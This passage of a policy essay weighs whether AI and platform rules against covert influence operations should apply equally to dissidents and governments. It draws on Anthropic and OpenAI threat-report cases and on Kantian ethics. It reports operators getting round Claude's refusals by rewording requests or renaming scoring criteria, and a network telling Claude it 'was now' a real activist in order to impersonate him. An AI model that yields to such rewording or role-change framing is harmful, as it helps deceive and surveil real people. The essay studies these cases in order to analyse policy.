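The pen name and the shared spokesperson are the hardest cases. Anthropic bans personas created "in order to mislead people about their origin or attribution". The activists could reply that they want to mislead the police, and that readers are deceived only as a side effect. That reply is fairly convincing for a bare pen name, which tells readers almost nothing about its owner, but much less so for a spokesperson with an invented childhood and career, because the activists add those details for readers to believe.

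The activists might solve the problem by disclosing that their spokesperson is a shared pseudonym. Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from one version of its persona rule. Political statements are none of these, but the same reasoning applies. Readers would no longer be misled about who was speaking in a way that matters to the rule, and the police would learn only that the name was false.

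### Clauses that affect dissidents without naming them

Some rules protect people who hide from their governments. Anthropic forbids customers to unmask or locate anonymous and pseudonymous people in order to harass, surveil or harm them. It also forbids customers to identify content for a government to censor. OpenAI bars attempts to profile people from their private information without authorisation, and it allows police and intelligence work only after its own review.

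Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian unit that used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on every mobile network in the country. An operator aligned with the Chinese government, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Anthropic banned the accounts in all three cases. It found that in nearly every surveillance case in the report, state-aligned operators were pursuing diaspora and dissident communities that the same governments had targeted before.

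Other clauses work against dissidents. Anthropic's customers must not "violate any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". In a country where insulting the president is a crime, a true article about his prisons may be illegal. Under a literal reading, an activist who drafts it at home breaks Anthropic's policy, while an exiled colleague who drafts the same article abroad does not. Meta's definition of foreign interference does the opposite and gives the exile the worse label. Anthropic's policy doesn't rule out using the clause against a government's critics, though that would seem inconsistent with its ban on helping governments censor. The company's threat report contains no sign that it has done so.

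Anthropic also forbids users to get around the terms of other platforms. If a platform requires real names, as Facebook did when it shut the Khaled Said page, an activist who used Claude to help run a page there under a false name could breach both companies' rules. The ban on material support for people "associated with" terrorism could also be applied to peaceful dissidents, because the policy does not specify who decides what terrorism is, and governments that jail peaceful opponents often call them terrorists.

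Limits on where people may use the service probably do more harm than any of these. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but it found that Iranian propagandists had got in using foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. A dissident in Tehran would have to do the same, and would break the rules just by logging in. An exile who shared an account with that dissident would also break them, because the policy forbids customers to provide access in unsupported regions. Propaganda institutions can probably cope with the blocks more easily, since they have the staff and money to replace lost accounts.

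Dissidents' precautions may also arouse suspicion. Anthropic lists VPNs, foreign phone numbers and rotated accounts among the ways influence operators hide who they are. Someone hiding from the secret police has good reasons to use at least the first two. Twitter's spam filter may have had the same problem in 2019.

### Who can get an exception

OpenAI can grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions" for otherwise forbidden uses it considers beneficial. It looks at the partner, the purpose, the safeguards and the partner's commitment to comply, and it may require written terms. An exception covers only the approved partner and use. The wording does not exclude human rights organisations, so one could in principle apply on behalf of activists. But the only example given concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement. OpenAI supports such uses if they "strengthen democratic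 governance" and meet other conditions, and its principles for them restrict mass domestic surveillance.

Anthropic's provision covers a narrower group, "certain governmental customers." The company may sign contracts with them that adapt its restrictions to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The policy does not list restrictions that every contract must keep. Anthropic has said that its ban on disinformation campaigns would still apply under one such set of exceptions, but this does not show what other contracts might allow.

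So Anthropic's policy is not completely actor-neutral. Its rules on deception apply to everyone by default, but the company has reserved the power to change them for governments, the customers dissidents have most reason to fear. Dissident groups can't negotiate such changes. This doesn't mean that any government has permission to run sockpuppets, and neither policy mentions such permission.

Anthropic has also recognised that legitimate work can look like misuse. A security researcher who looks for weaknesses in a bank's network, for example, sends Claude much the same requests as a thief would. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which approved users can get adjusted safeguards. Dissidents face a similar problem, but Anthropic's policy mentions no programme for political speech. One reason may be that a network's owner can consent to a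 test, which gives Anthropic something to check, while nobody can consent to a fake grassroots campaign on behalf of the public it deceives.

### Nine operations that Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's September 2026 report reviews misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its section on influence operations describes nine cases and is the best single record of enforcement.

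| Who ran the operation | Main audience | Whose interests it served |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking operator whom Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence | Central African Republic | Russia and the country's government |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Six continents | Apparently whoever paid |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul | Malaysia | Included the sitting prime minister |
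| Four people producing material for Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and worldwide | Russia |
| People working in or for three Iranian propaganda institutions | Iran and abroad | Iran's government |
| One person in rural Bangladesh | Rural Bangladesh | The Awami League, a party out of power |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian movement | Iranians at home and abroad | The movement |
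| One person, apparently a Kenyan marketer | Kenya | Plausibly the ruling coalition |
| One person whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | UN bodies and social media | The Emirati government |

Four of the nine operations worked for authoritarian governments or their media. The Emirati case shows that a state can closely imitate the people it might otherwise silence. The operator set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The operator also used the name of a Sudanese human rights group, and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses to the war in Sudan. Neither speech was to mention the Emirates. About 300 fake influencer accounts supported the campaign.

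The influence-for-hire companies had no fixed politics. LKM used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in roughly 20 languages, sometimes rewriting the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic found signs that a customer had an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but it could not establish who the customers were and found no evidence that a government directed the operation. If Anthropic's rule had required proof of a state sponsor, it would not have covered this operation.

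Anthropic describes the Bangladeshi operation as serving an opposition party, the Awami League, which lost power in the uprising of July 2024. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the operation. The operator used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for party supporters with limited literacy, remarking that "no one knows the news is fake". Whether this person was a dissident is debatable. Supporters of a party that recently lost power may face repression, but losing power doesn't make someone a dissident, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the operator hid out of fear of repression.

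### An exiled opposition movement

The Iranian exiles fit the definition much better. Anthropic linked their operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. The movement opposes a government that imprisons its critics. At least four of the people involved worked for the council's official media. The operation had an approval committee, and its participants often referred to the movement's leadership, so Anthropic thinks it was probably centrally directed but could not confirm how much control there was.

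Some of what they did resembles what the twelve activists asked for. They used AI to generate Persian-speaking presenters who looked like ordinary Iranians, and hid that the presenters were artificial. They also ran groups of Instagram accounts whose first posts avoided the movement's name, so that its messages would pass for neutral news. A dissident group might defend both practices by pointing out that openly supporting the movement could be dangerous inside Iran.

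The rest is harder to defend. Members of the network had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to learn his writing style. They then told Claude that it was now him and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who were unaware of this as far as Anthropic knows. The impersonation accounts also sent an invented news story to more than 30 people. Another part of the operation collected material from over 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. The network compiled psychological profiles of dozens of these people from about 52,000 archived messages.

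Those profiles could have put other Iranians in danger, because a list of government opponents with their cities and arrest records would be valuable to the security services if they obtained it, whatever its authors intended. The operation also attacked rival opponents of the government, including supporters of the Pahlavi family, Iran's former monarchs, one of whom it smeared with a fabricated video.

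Anthropic banned the accounts and published identifying details of the network, as it did in the government cases. This shows that opposing an authoritarian state does not exempt a group from Anthropic's rules. The case is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would treat a group whose only offence was to hide its members' identities, because the exiles also impersonated a real person, profiled people without their consent and spread falsehoods. Any one of these would have broken the policy even if Anthropic had allowed dissidents to use invented names.

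### OpenAI's record

The operations in OpenAI's reports also vary, but none described in the reports below came from a movement resisting an authoritarian government. OpenAI's June 2025 report covered ten cases of various kinds of misuse, four of them probably Chinese in origin. In one of those four, a user who claimed to work for China's propaganda department was part of a group that produced hundreds of comments to accompany a video smearing Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist critical of Chinese investment. OpenAI counted 220 generated comments, and TikTok displayed 199 under the video, which suggested that most of the visible engagement was AI-generated.

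The same report covered Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines that used ChatGPT to write thousands of short comments praising President Bongbong Marcos or criticising his vice-president. Dozens of nearly empty TikTok accounts posted them. OpenAI banned the company's accounts even though Marcos was elected and the company was addressing other Filipinos. OpenAI believes the company tried several times to return.

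In a February 2026 case that had little to do with any government, accounts in several countries defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. One of the accounts was connected to a for-hire operator in Pakistan. The accounts posed as Argentine news outlets and left angry comments about Rudnev under Rolling Stone Argentina's posts about music, after the magazine had written about him. OpenAI called this typical of astroturfing. It also banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network that published under its own brand while supplying comments to accounts with no visible connection to it.

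In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two state-linked campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that hid behind invented experts or journalists. The Russian operators used a made-up identity to control a supposed research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they recruited local researchers who did genuine work and apparently did not know whom they were working for. An investigator who looked only at those researchers would have seen honest people with opinions about Ukraine and missed the deception by the operators who controlled the centre.

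### What the models refused

A model can refuse a request before investigators ban anyone. Claude refused to help the Russian operator in the Central African Republic name real individuals as militants, which could have led the security forces to act against them. It also objected to a fabricated dossier on a Malaysian opposition politician, which it recognised as material for defamation. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister when a user described it openly.

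These refusals had limited effect. In Malaysia, the operators negotiated milder wording and kept building their system. In the Central African case, Claude pointed out that the operator was scoring radio staff on their politics, so the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. Anthropic mentions no refusal in the Bangladeshi case, in which a program requested batches of invented news.

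The examples are too few to give a refusal rate, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable. They suggest that Claude objected more readily to a visible threat to a named person than to concealment. That makes sense, because a single request can reveal danger to a named person, while a fake grassroots movement may consist of fifty harmless-looking posts. A model that behaved this way would probably help a dissident write one truthful article under a pen name with little objection, and it might also help invent fifty supporters until the company examined the account as a whole.

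### Whether investigators concentrate on authoritarian states

One plausible reading of this record is that the companies write rules that apply to all actors but look hardest for authoritarian governments. OpenAI has more or less said so. In June 2025 it said its aims included preventing AI use "by authoritarian regimes to amass power and control their citizens". Its October 2025 report devoted a chapter to "authoritarian-linked abuses", with China as the example. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) went further and said OpenAI's mission includes action against "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" that coerce critics or interfere covertly in democracies.

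The 2025 statement is a little less one-sided than it first appears, because it lists covert influence operations after the passage on authoritarian regimes, beside scams and spam, with no mention of who runs them.

The bans support only part of this reading. Governments and their media account for four of Anthropic's nine cases, and OpenAI has banned people who promoted an elected president and an alleged cult leader. The companies also don't pursue only America's adversaries, since the United Arab Emirates is a close American partner. Anthropic's action against the Iranian exiles is especially hard to explain if its investigators care only about authoritarian states, because the exiles were trying to bring one down.

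The published cases can't show how the companies divide their time. Anthropic describes its examples as the "most notable and novel" it has found, not as typical. Outsiders also influence what the companies find. A tip from an investigative group that studies the Wagner mercenaries led Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from Meta led OpenAI to a Russian campaign elsewhere in Africa. Researchers who spend much of their time on Russia will produce many leads about Russia, even if the companies have no preference for investigating it. The Kenyan case, which served no foreign power, began with a tip from OpenAI. To separate a real preference from these effects, outsiders would need totals for all the accounts each company investigated, including those it left alone.

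A company's own interests may also affect its choices. In June 2026 OpenAI exposed two separate clusters of probably Chinese accounts. One was the cluster that had blamed data centres for high electricity prices. The other criticised American tariffs and was connected to a network of probably fake accounts that seem to have spread false claims about leaked ChatGPT data. OpenAI considered the attacks on itself and on data centres significant because the accounts were testing messages against the infrastructure behind American AI, but it did not suggest that they had swayed the public. The accounts were deceptive and broke the rules, but OpenAI builds data centres, and it is more likely to notice a covert campaign against its own business than an equally small one against somebody else's.

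Even where the companies apply the same penalty to everyone, the consequences differ. Anthropic bans the accounts, publishes what it knows about who ran them and shares information with other companies and, "where appropriate", with authorities. It doesn't specify which authorities, though they probably don't include the governments that dissidents are hiding from. But those governments can read the public report. Exposure would embarrass an Emirati official. In the Bangladeshi case, however, Anthropic withheld the operator's name but published the district, the party the operator supported and the fact that the operator worked alone, which could have helped local police find that person.

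## The case for one rule for everyone

Anthropic banned the Iranian exiles and the Emirati operator under the same rules. A defender of actor-neutral rules would say it was right to, because both had deceived the people they were addressing. The idea that deception alone should decide such cases took shape at Facebook, which had earlier removed accounts because of who ran them. François and douek (2021) recount in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* that in April 2018 Facebook removed a set of Pages and accounts "solely because they were controlled by the IRA", the Internet Research Agency. Three months later Facebook introduced the category of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and by October 2019 Gleicher was describing its removals as "not based on who the actors behind it are".

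### Actors, behaviour and content

The usual terms for this choice come from Camille François, then at Graphika, a company that investigates online influence campaigns. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) separates three things a rule can target. Actors are the people who knowingly run a deceptive campaign and hide their identity and intent. Behaviour covers the techniques that exaggerate a campaign's reach, from automated accounts to paid engagement. Content is what the posts say. François observed that American public debate was mostly about actors, technology companies had concentrated on behaviour, and governments worried most about content. Her framework has influenced many of the largest technology companies, according to Brookings' *Camille François on COVID-19 and the ABCs of disinformation*. A later version from the Carnegie Endowment (2020), intended for EU institutions,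 adds degree and effect.

The framework leaves platforms a lot of discretion, as their action against QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy movement, shows. François and douek describe how, in 2020, Twitter removed QAnon accounts for their behaviour, Facebook classed the movement as a dangerous actor, and YouTube banned some of its content.

François doesn't recommend an actor-neutral rule. She wrote that each of the three matters and that a policy built around one kind of remedy is insufficient. Gleicher came closer, but he was explaining a company's policy and never set out a complete argument. Put together from their work and that of their critics, the argument has four premises:

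1. A covert campaign wrongs its audience, whoever runs it.
2. A company that exempts causes it likes takes sides in politics, and loses the trust that lets it act against any government, including democratic ones.
3. If a rule depends on who users are, some users will lie about who they are.
4. Outsiders can check a clear rule and users can appeal under it, but neither is possible with case-by-case judgement.

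### What the audience loses

In *Testimony of Nathaniel Gleicher* (2019), Gleicher told a congressional subcommittee that Facebook banned coordinated inauthentic behaviour "so people trust the connections they make". On this view, the rule exists for the benefit of readers, and someone who spends an evening arguing with a fake bus driver has wasted that time whether a government ministry or an exile created the account.

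The philosophers Kerr and Scharp (2020), in *The Information in Emotion Communication*, endorse Gleicher's reasoning. They argue that a campaign is wrong because of how it shares information, regardless of what the information is. They also discuss the philosopher Jason Stanley's distinction between propaganda that advances the ideals it appeals to and propaganda that erodes them. Kerr and Scharp don't apply this distinction to dissidents, but it poses a problem for the twelve activists, who would appeal to the principle that the people should be heard while passing off two hundred invented citizens as real ones.

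The invented citizens could also put real people at risk. François describes the goal of deceptive behaviour as making a few people appear to have the impact of many. A factory worker might join a strike because two hundred others seem ready to, but might stay at work if he knew there were only twelve. If he walks out almost alone, he may lose his job or go to prison, even if the activists meant well.

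At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in June 2020, Congressman Jim Himes challenged Gleicher, saying there was "nothing good or bad about authenticity" (transcript, *Emerging Trends in Online Foreign Influence Operations*, 2020). His example was Sarajevo, where Muslims, Croats and Serbs had come together for the 1984 Olympics. In the 1990s the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic injected what Himes sarcastically called "some authenticity", meaning sincere hatred of Muslims. If authenticity has no value in itself, a false name that protects a truthful critic can't be wrong merely because it is inauthentic. Gleicher agreed that debate should be constructive as well as authentic, but he answered mainly by explaining how Facebook ranked posts.

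He could have given a better reply, which is that a ban on deception only requires deception to be bad, not authenticity to be good, and that a company can deal with sincere hatred under its rules on incitement. Himes's point still weakens the case somewhat, because it suggests that how wrong a deception is depends on what the audience is deceived about. The worker who miscounts his fellow strikers may have lost a great deal, while a reader who doesn't know a prison critic's real name has lost very little.

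A defender of neutrality can accept this, since a rule can treat invented crowds more severely than pen names regardless of who uses them. Government deception is harder to fit into a neutral rule, because a government can also arrest the people it fails to persuade. Facebook dealt with this by penalizing governments more heavily. The premise establishes that deceiving readers wrongs them, but it doesn't settle whether resisting a dictatorship could justify that wrong.

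### Taking sides

In December 2020 Facebook removed two opposing networks, one from Russia and one from France. Each had tried to expose the other, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Stoking Conflict by Keystroke*. The Russian network mainly targeted the Central African Republic. Facebook took down 61 of its accounts and 29 of its Pages, according to the company's *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia* (2020). Investigators traced the French network to "individuals associated with French military", according to an Associated Press report carried by NDTV. One of its posts called Russian imperialists "a gangrene on Mali", and another advertised a French aid programme worth 1.2 billion euros. Facebook told the Associated Press that it had never before acted against a network tied to people associated with a Western government.

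The French operators had about as good an excuse as a covert campaign can have, since they were partly exposing a Russian one. François and douek add that the French government had been sending Facebook evidence about the Russian campaign. Facebook's rule required it to establish only that the accounts were deceptive and worked together. If the rule had exempted good causes, Facebook would also have had to decide whether countering Russia in Africa qualified, and to do so a few weeks before an election there.

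American operations provide a similar test, and a harder one for American companies. In 2022 a research report called "Unheard Voice" described fake personas that spread pro-American narratives in the Middle East and Central Asia. Some shared links to websites whose footers named the US military's Central Command as sponsor, according to Lawfare, and some of the material repeated rumours that Afghan refugees' bodies had come back from Iran with organs missing. Facebook and Twitter shut down fake accounts that they suspected the US military of creating. According to AFP's *Is the Pentagon using Twitter for disinformation?* (2022), a Pentagon spokesman confirmed a review of psychological operations but would not say whether the military had run the accounts.

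Critics can answer that a company also takes sides when it treats governments and dissidents alike. A government barred from using sockpuppets still has broadcasters and press officers and can speak freely under its own name, whereas dissidents under the same rule may have no safe channel left.

Defenders of a single rule usually reply that exemptions would be worse. A company that exempted Iranian exiles would next have to rule on Bangladeshi party loyalists, Balochi separatists and every other group that described its enemy as a tyranny. Any government it later acted against could point to the causes it had favoured. In *What more could we want from social media platforms*, Jakub Kalenský, a writer on disinformation, notes that judging behaviour also lets companies dismiss the complaint that they act as a "Ministry of Truth", although he thinks the approach has clear weaknesses too.

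This argument is persuasive about the burden of choosing among causes, but less so about trust, which nobody seems to have measured. Twitter's spam filter took no account of politics in 2019, and Senator Rubio still called the company a Chinese government censor. The French and American cases do show that companies with an actor-neutral rule were able to use it against democratic governments.

The AI companies' exceptions for government customers are a more direct problem for the neutral position. A company can't credibly tell a dissident that it never considers who is asking if it reserves the right to negotiate different terms with a ministry. Defending these exceptions means accepting that the actor can matter, so a consistent supporter of the neutral position has to oppose them, or at least insist that no contract may permit deception of the public.

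### Wording, enforcement and effect

People who call a rule neutral may mean that its text sets the same conditions for everyone. They may mean that the company looks equally hard for violations by different groups and treats similar violations alike. Or they may mean that the rule burdens different groups equally. A rule can easily be neutral in its wording but not in its enforcement or effect.

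Enforcement is difficult to judge from outside. Gleicher (2020), in *Testimony of Nathaniel Gleicher*, told Congress that Facebook had removed 18 networks so far that year, including three from Russia, two from Iran and two from the United States. The American removals are some evidence that Facebook was willing to act at home. But François and douek cite reporting and independent analysis that suggest platforms favoured some countries over others and gave priority to cases that might embarrass the companies. By the end of August 2021, Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65 and Twitter 38. Google and Twitter disclosed none of the American domestic campaigns that Facebook did, even where the activity had spread across several platforms. Twitter may have suspended the accounts without listing them because no state was involved.

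In 2020, two years before "Unheard Voice", Facebook and Twitter staff also contacted the Pentagon about fake accounts that they suspected it of running, and a Facebook executive warned an official there that America's adversaries could find them too. Facebook probably would not have given Iran the same warning. The companies enforced the rule by removing accounts in either case, but they treated the Pentagon differently from other suspected offenders.

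The clearest example of unequal effect comes from Facebook. Its *Content Standards Forum* (2018), the minutes of an internal policy meeting, describes an automated spam filter that disabled the accounts of Indian journalists. Several had repeatedly shared their own articles from web domains that Facebook associated with low-quality material or advertising farms. The filter took no account of nationality or profession. A staff member explained that by applying its standard filters, Facebook had failed to capture "what the Internet looks like in India".

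The argument for one rule is mainly an argument for neutral wording. It also requires reasonably even enforcement, because a company that looks only for operations by its country's enemies won't earn trust by citing a neutral rule. Even then, the rule can't affect everyone equally, because any limit on concealment most burdens people with something to fear. Human review or a working appeal can reduce that burden but not remove it. Defenders of one rule must therefore argue that protecting audiences is worth the unequal burden, which may be true but doesn't follow from the rule's neutral wording.

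### Lies about identity

An AI company usually knows little about a customer beyond what the customer types. If it helped dissidents run sockpuppets, a propaganda office could get the same help by claiming to be dissidents. Impostors already pose as activists. Gleicher told the 2020 hearing that Facebook had removed isolated accounts that impersonated activists during that year's protests over racial injustice, and the Emirati operator used the name of a Sudanese human rights group.

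Investigation can expose impostors, but it takes time. On 11 September 2014, Twitter accounts spread false news of a toxic chemical accident in Louisiana. François recounts that officials soon recognised the hoax, but the large platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency was behind it. A rule that depended on the actor would have had to wait for that confirmation, while a rule about conduct could apply as soon as someone noticed that the accounts were working together. Attribution can also be wrong. François and douek note that Twitter once attributed 228 accounts to Russia and later decided that they were more likely to be Venezuelan.

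Open actors can also be hard to classify. After Chinese state media bought advertisements against the Hong Kong protests in 2019, Twitter stopped accepting advertising from state-controlled media but continued to accept it from independent public broadcasters. François predicted that Twitter would have trouble telling the two apart, even though these organisations have registered offices and published accounts. Small covert groups of dissidents have neither, which makes them harder to classify.

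One objection is that fraud is a poor reason to abolish an exemption. Doctors are still allowed to prescribe drugs even though some people forge prescriptions. Anthropic already verifies security researchers before relaxing some safeguards for them, and Facebook once accepted Nadine Wahab's identity in place of the Egyptian organisers' own.

A pharmacist can telephone the doctor, but an anonymous dissident may have nobody to vouch for them, and a company that asks for proof collects the names that the police want. Verification would therefore be difficult and risky, and it would exclude some of the people who most need an exemption, but it would not necessarily fail. If trusted organisations could identify most genuine applicants and reject most false ones, the risk of lies would be a reason to design an exemption carefully rather than refuse one.

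### Rules that outsiders can check

The legal scholar evelyn douek disputed the claim that these rules are objective. The Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020) quotes her Slate article, in which she called defining coordination and inauthenticity "far from a value-free judgment call". She argued that almost everyone who posts online is trying to please an algorithm to some extent, so both qualities are "matters of degree", and that actors of every kind will exploit the ambiguity. If she is right, a company that says it judges only behaviour may be making political choices without admitting it, or perhaps even realising it.

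Facebook's staff had faced this problem two years earlier. According to the 2018 minutes, the company had removed the Page of Alternative for Sweden, a nationalist party, because the party was covertly coordinating the sharing of posts to make them look more popular. Someone at the meeting asked how this differed from a party holding a secret conference call with its social media managers. The answer was that the behaviour "wasn't necessarily a secret" and that outright removal might not be the right response, even though Facebook had already removed the Page.

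In September 2020, Facebook and Twitter acted against accounts linked to Turning Point Action, an American conservative group, over a coordinated effort to post political comments and replies. McGregor (2020) made a similar argument about this case in *What Even Is 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior' on Platforms?*, writing that enlisting supporters for coordinated posting is "actually a routine campaign practice" (quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*).

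Facebook answered that its definition required fake accounts. It explained that content alone is an unreliable sign of a deceptive campaign, because such campaigns reuse real people's posts, and real people unknowingly share the campaigns' memes. Investigators can usually establish whether an account belongs to the person it names more easily than whether enthusiasm is spontaneous. The requirement therefore removes some, but not all, of the discretion that douek objected to. For example, Facebook rejected the name Michael Anti had published under for a decade. The requirement also helps AI companies less, since they often see a draft before any account exists. OpenAI bans deceit without defining it, and douek's criticism applies to that word at least as well as to "inauthentic".

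Defenders of neutrality can reasonably reply to Douek that an exemption would make the vagueness worse. A company with a context-sensitive rule would still have to define deception and coordination, and it would also have to decide who counts as a dissident and which governments are repressive enough to justify the exemption. Each of these decisions would give the company another chance to hide a preference.

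But clarity and neutrality are different properties. "Anyone in a country on this published list may use an invented name" is a clear rule that depends on circumstances, while "No deceit" is neutral but unclear. A clear rule also doesn't guarantee that anyone can check how a company applies it. François and douek point out that decisions about manipulation are not "objective, technical determinations", and that the label a company chooses affects what the public learns. A company that calls a removal an information operation may publish a detailed account and share data with researchers, but if it calls the same removal spam, it may only include the accounts in a quarterly total. The Tunisian bloggers lost their accounts under an actor-neutral rule, and the appeal process was no use to most of them.

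So the demand for rules that people can check supports precise definitions, published reasons and appeals that work. It supports neutrality only to the extent that a rule with fewer conditions is easier to write precisely and apply consistently, which is a real advantage but a smaller one than the premise suggests.

### Two verdicts on the five requests

How much help the twelve activists would get depends on how strictly a company interprets the ban on deception. Under a strict interpretation, nobody may hide who is behind an organised political message. Under a milder one, people may withhold their names but may not invent speakers or impersonate real people.

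| Request | Strict version | Milder version |
|---|---|---|
| A true article under a pen name | Refuse, because readers can't tell that an organised group is behind it | Accept, because anyone may use a pen name |
| An artificial presenter who reads true news | Accept only if the video is labelled as artificial and names the group | Accept if the video is labelled as artificial |
| A spokesperson persona shared by several members | Refuse | Refuse, unless the group discloses that the name is shared |
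| Two hundred invented citizens | Refuse | Refuse |
| A forged ministry memo | Refuse | Refuse |

François's paper supports the milder version on pen names. She wrote that anonymity and pseudonymity protect "vulnerable voices", and that banning them would do little to stop well-funded military and intelligence services. The milder version also avoids false claims, because a user who wants a pen name doesn't have to prove anything.

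The drawback of the milder version is that its permission extends to everyone. Suppose an army colonel asks for help with a truthful article praising the army, to be published under a pen name in a country where the army jails its critics. A company that follows the milder version has to help the colonel as readily as the woman who writes about the prisons, while one that follows the strict version has to refuse both. Anyone who would help the woman but not the colonel wants a rule that depends on who is asking.

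## The case for treating dissidents differently from states

A woman who writes about her country's prisons and a colonel who praises its army may both want to hide their names, but only she will go to jail if the government learns hers. Under a context-sensitive rule, an AI company could take that danger into account and help her while refusing him. The case for such a rule rests on three claims: governments have more power than their critics, governments have duties of honesty that private citizens lack, and people who face serious injustice may sometimes deceive. Each claim supports some special treatment for dissidents, but not always the same kind.

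### Unequal power

A government that loses its fake personas still has its broadcasters, its police and often its own AI models. It can also close the channels its critics would otherwise use. In 2017 the free-expression monitors of four international bodies, including the UN and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, issued the *Joint Declaration on Freedom of Expression and “Fake News”, Disinformation and Propaganda*. The declaration deplored government methods such as denying journalists accreditation, prosecuting them for political reasons, blocking websites and pressing companies to remove content.

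Many governments also forbid people to hide their identities. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on free expression, collected examples in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2015). Iran required customers of internet cafes to register their real names in 2012, Vietnam outlawed pseudonyms in 2013, and Russia made bloggers with 3,000 or more daily readers identify themselves publicly. Kaye observed that under heavy censorship, tools that hide a user's identity may be the only way to share information. Governments, by contrast, still have wiretaps, location tracking and physical surveillance.

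An equal ban may therefore take away a dissident's only safe method, while a propaganda office would still have many others. That is a good reason to help the dissident, but it doesn't settle what kind of help to give. A ban on counterfeiting also burdens the poor more than the rich, but that doesn't justify letting the poor print money. A dissident who lacks a safe channel can get one by using a pen name. Inventing two hundred citizens doesn't solve that problem, because the twelve activists would already need a working channel to post those citizens' messages.

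If the activists posted as invented citizens, readers would know even less about what their real neighbours think. This would be true even if, as the activists might argue, the government already fills that channel with its own invented citizens and they only want to keep up.

### What governments owe the public

The four monitors held governments to a stricter standard than private speakers. They wrote that state actors should not make, sponsor or encourage statements that they know, or reasonably should know, to be false. They also wrote that the right to share information isn't limited to "correct" statements, and that governments should abolish general bans on "false news". They added that this right doesn't excuse officials who knowingly or recklessly spread falsehoods.

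This difference reflects how human rights law works. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 168 member states when Kaye wrote, gives rights to people and duties to governments. A citizen who lies may wrong somebody, but a government that lies to its population interferes with rights it has promised to protect.

The same law gives some protection to people who hide their identities. According to Kaye, the Covenant's negotiators rejected a proposal to add the words "anonymity is not permitted", partly because authors might need protection and the clause might have prevented pen names. Kaye also mentioned fake social media accounts as one way for people to hide their identities. A government that restricts anonymity must do so by law, for a legitimate purpose, and by the least intrusive means that would work. Kaye thought a general restriction on huge numbers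 of people, with no assessment of individual cases, would almost certainly fail that test.

Neither document supports a full exemption for dissidents. Kaye defended accounts that hide a person's identity, and twelve people are hidden as well by twelve accounts as by two hundred. The monitors' rule for governments concerns false statements, so a ministry that used sockpuppets to spread accurate news might not break it. Their declaration is also a set of recommendations, not a treaty. Kaye wrote that companies should respect human rights wherever their users live, but he left a full account of their role for later work.

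The monitors advised companies to base their rules for removing users' content on "objectively justifiable criteria rather than ideological or political goals", and to enforce them consistently. An exemption for movements that a company admires would fail that standard. An exemption for anyone who faces prison for peaceful speech might pass, because a company could examine a country's laws and court records without judging the speaker's cause. Heavier penalties for governments would pass more easily, because the declaration already holds governments to a stricter duty.

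### The murderer at the door

A legal right to hide doesn't settle whether deception is ever morally right. The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that lying is always wrong, even to a murderer who asks at the door whether his intended victim is inside. He thought liars were responsible for whatever followed, so if the victim had slipped out unnoticed and the lie sent the murderer into the street to meet him, the liar might be to blame for the death.

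Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, argued that one of Kant's own principles allows the lie to the murderer. The test in the Formula of Universal Law is whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone in the same situation did it. A false promise to repay a loan fails, because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them. The lie to the murderer passes, because he has to conceal his purpose to get an answer and so assumes that the householder takes him for an ordinary visitor. Even if everyone lied to people they knew were murderers, he wouldn't expect the householder to lie to him. Korsgaard concluded that people may lie to a deceiver to counteract the deception. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* disputes this and argues that the formula forbids the lie.

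Another of Kant's principles, the Formula of Humanity, forbids people to treat others merely as means. Korsgaard reads it as forbidding any action that the other person could not possibly agree to. Every lie breaks it, because a lie only works on someone who doesn't know about it. She therefore proposed a two-level theory in which the Formula of Humanity governs ordinary life. In evil circumstances it becomes a goal to work towards, and people may depart from it if following it would make them "a tool of evil". Even then, they may not do anything that the less strict Formula of Universal Law forbids.

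A dictatorship doesn't quite match the example of the murderer at the door. Korsgaard thinks a householder should normally just refuse to answer a murderer who announces his intentions, and a government that openly jails its critics isn't hiding its own. But she also allows people to resist force with lies if they can't resist it with force, and most dissidents are more or less in that position. She mentions Cardinal Newman's suggestion of knocking the murderer down and calling the police, which doesn't help someone threatened by the police.

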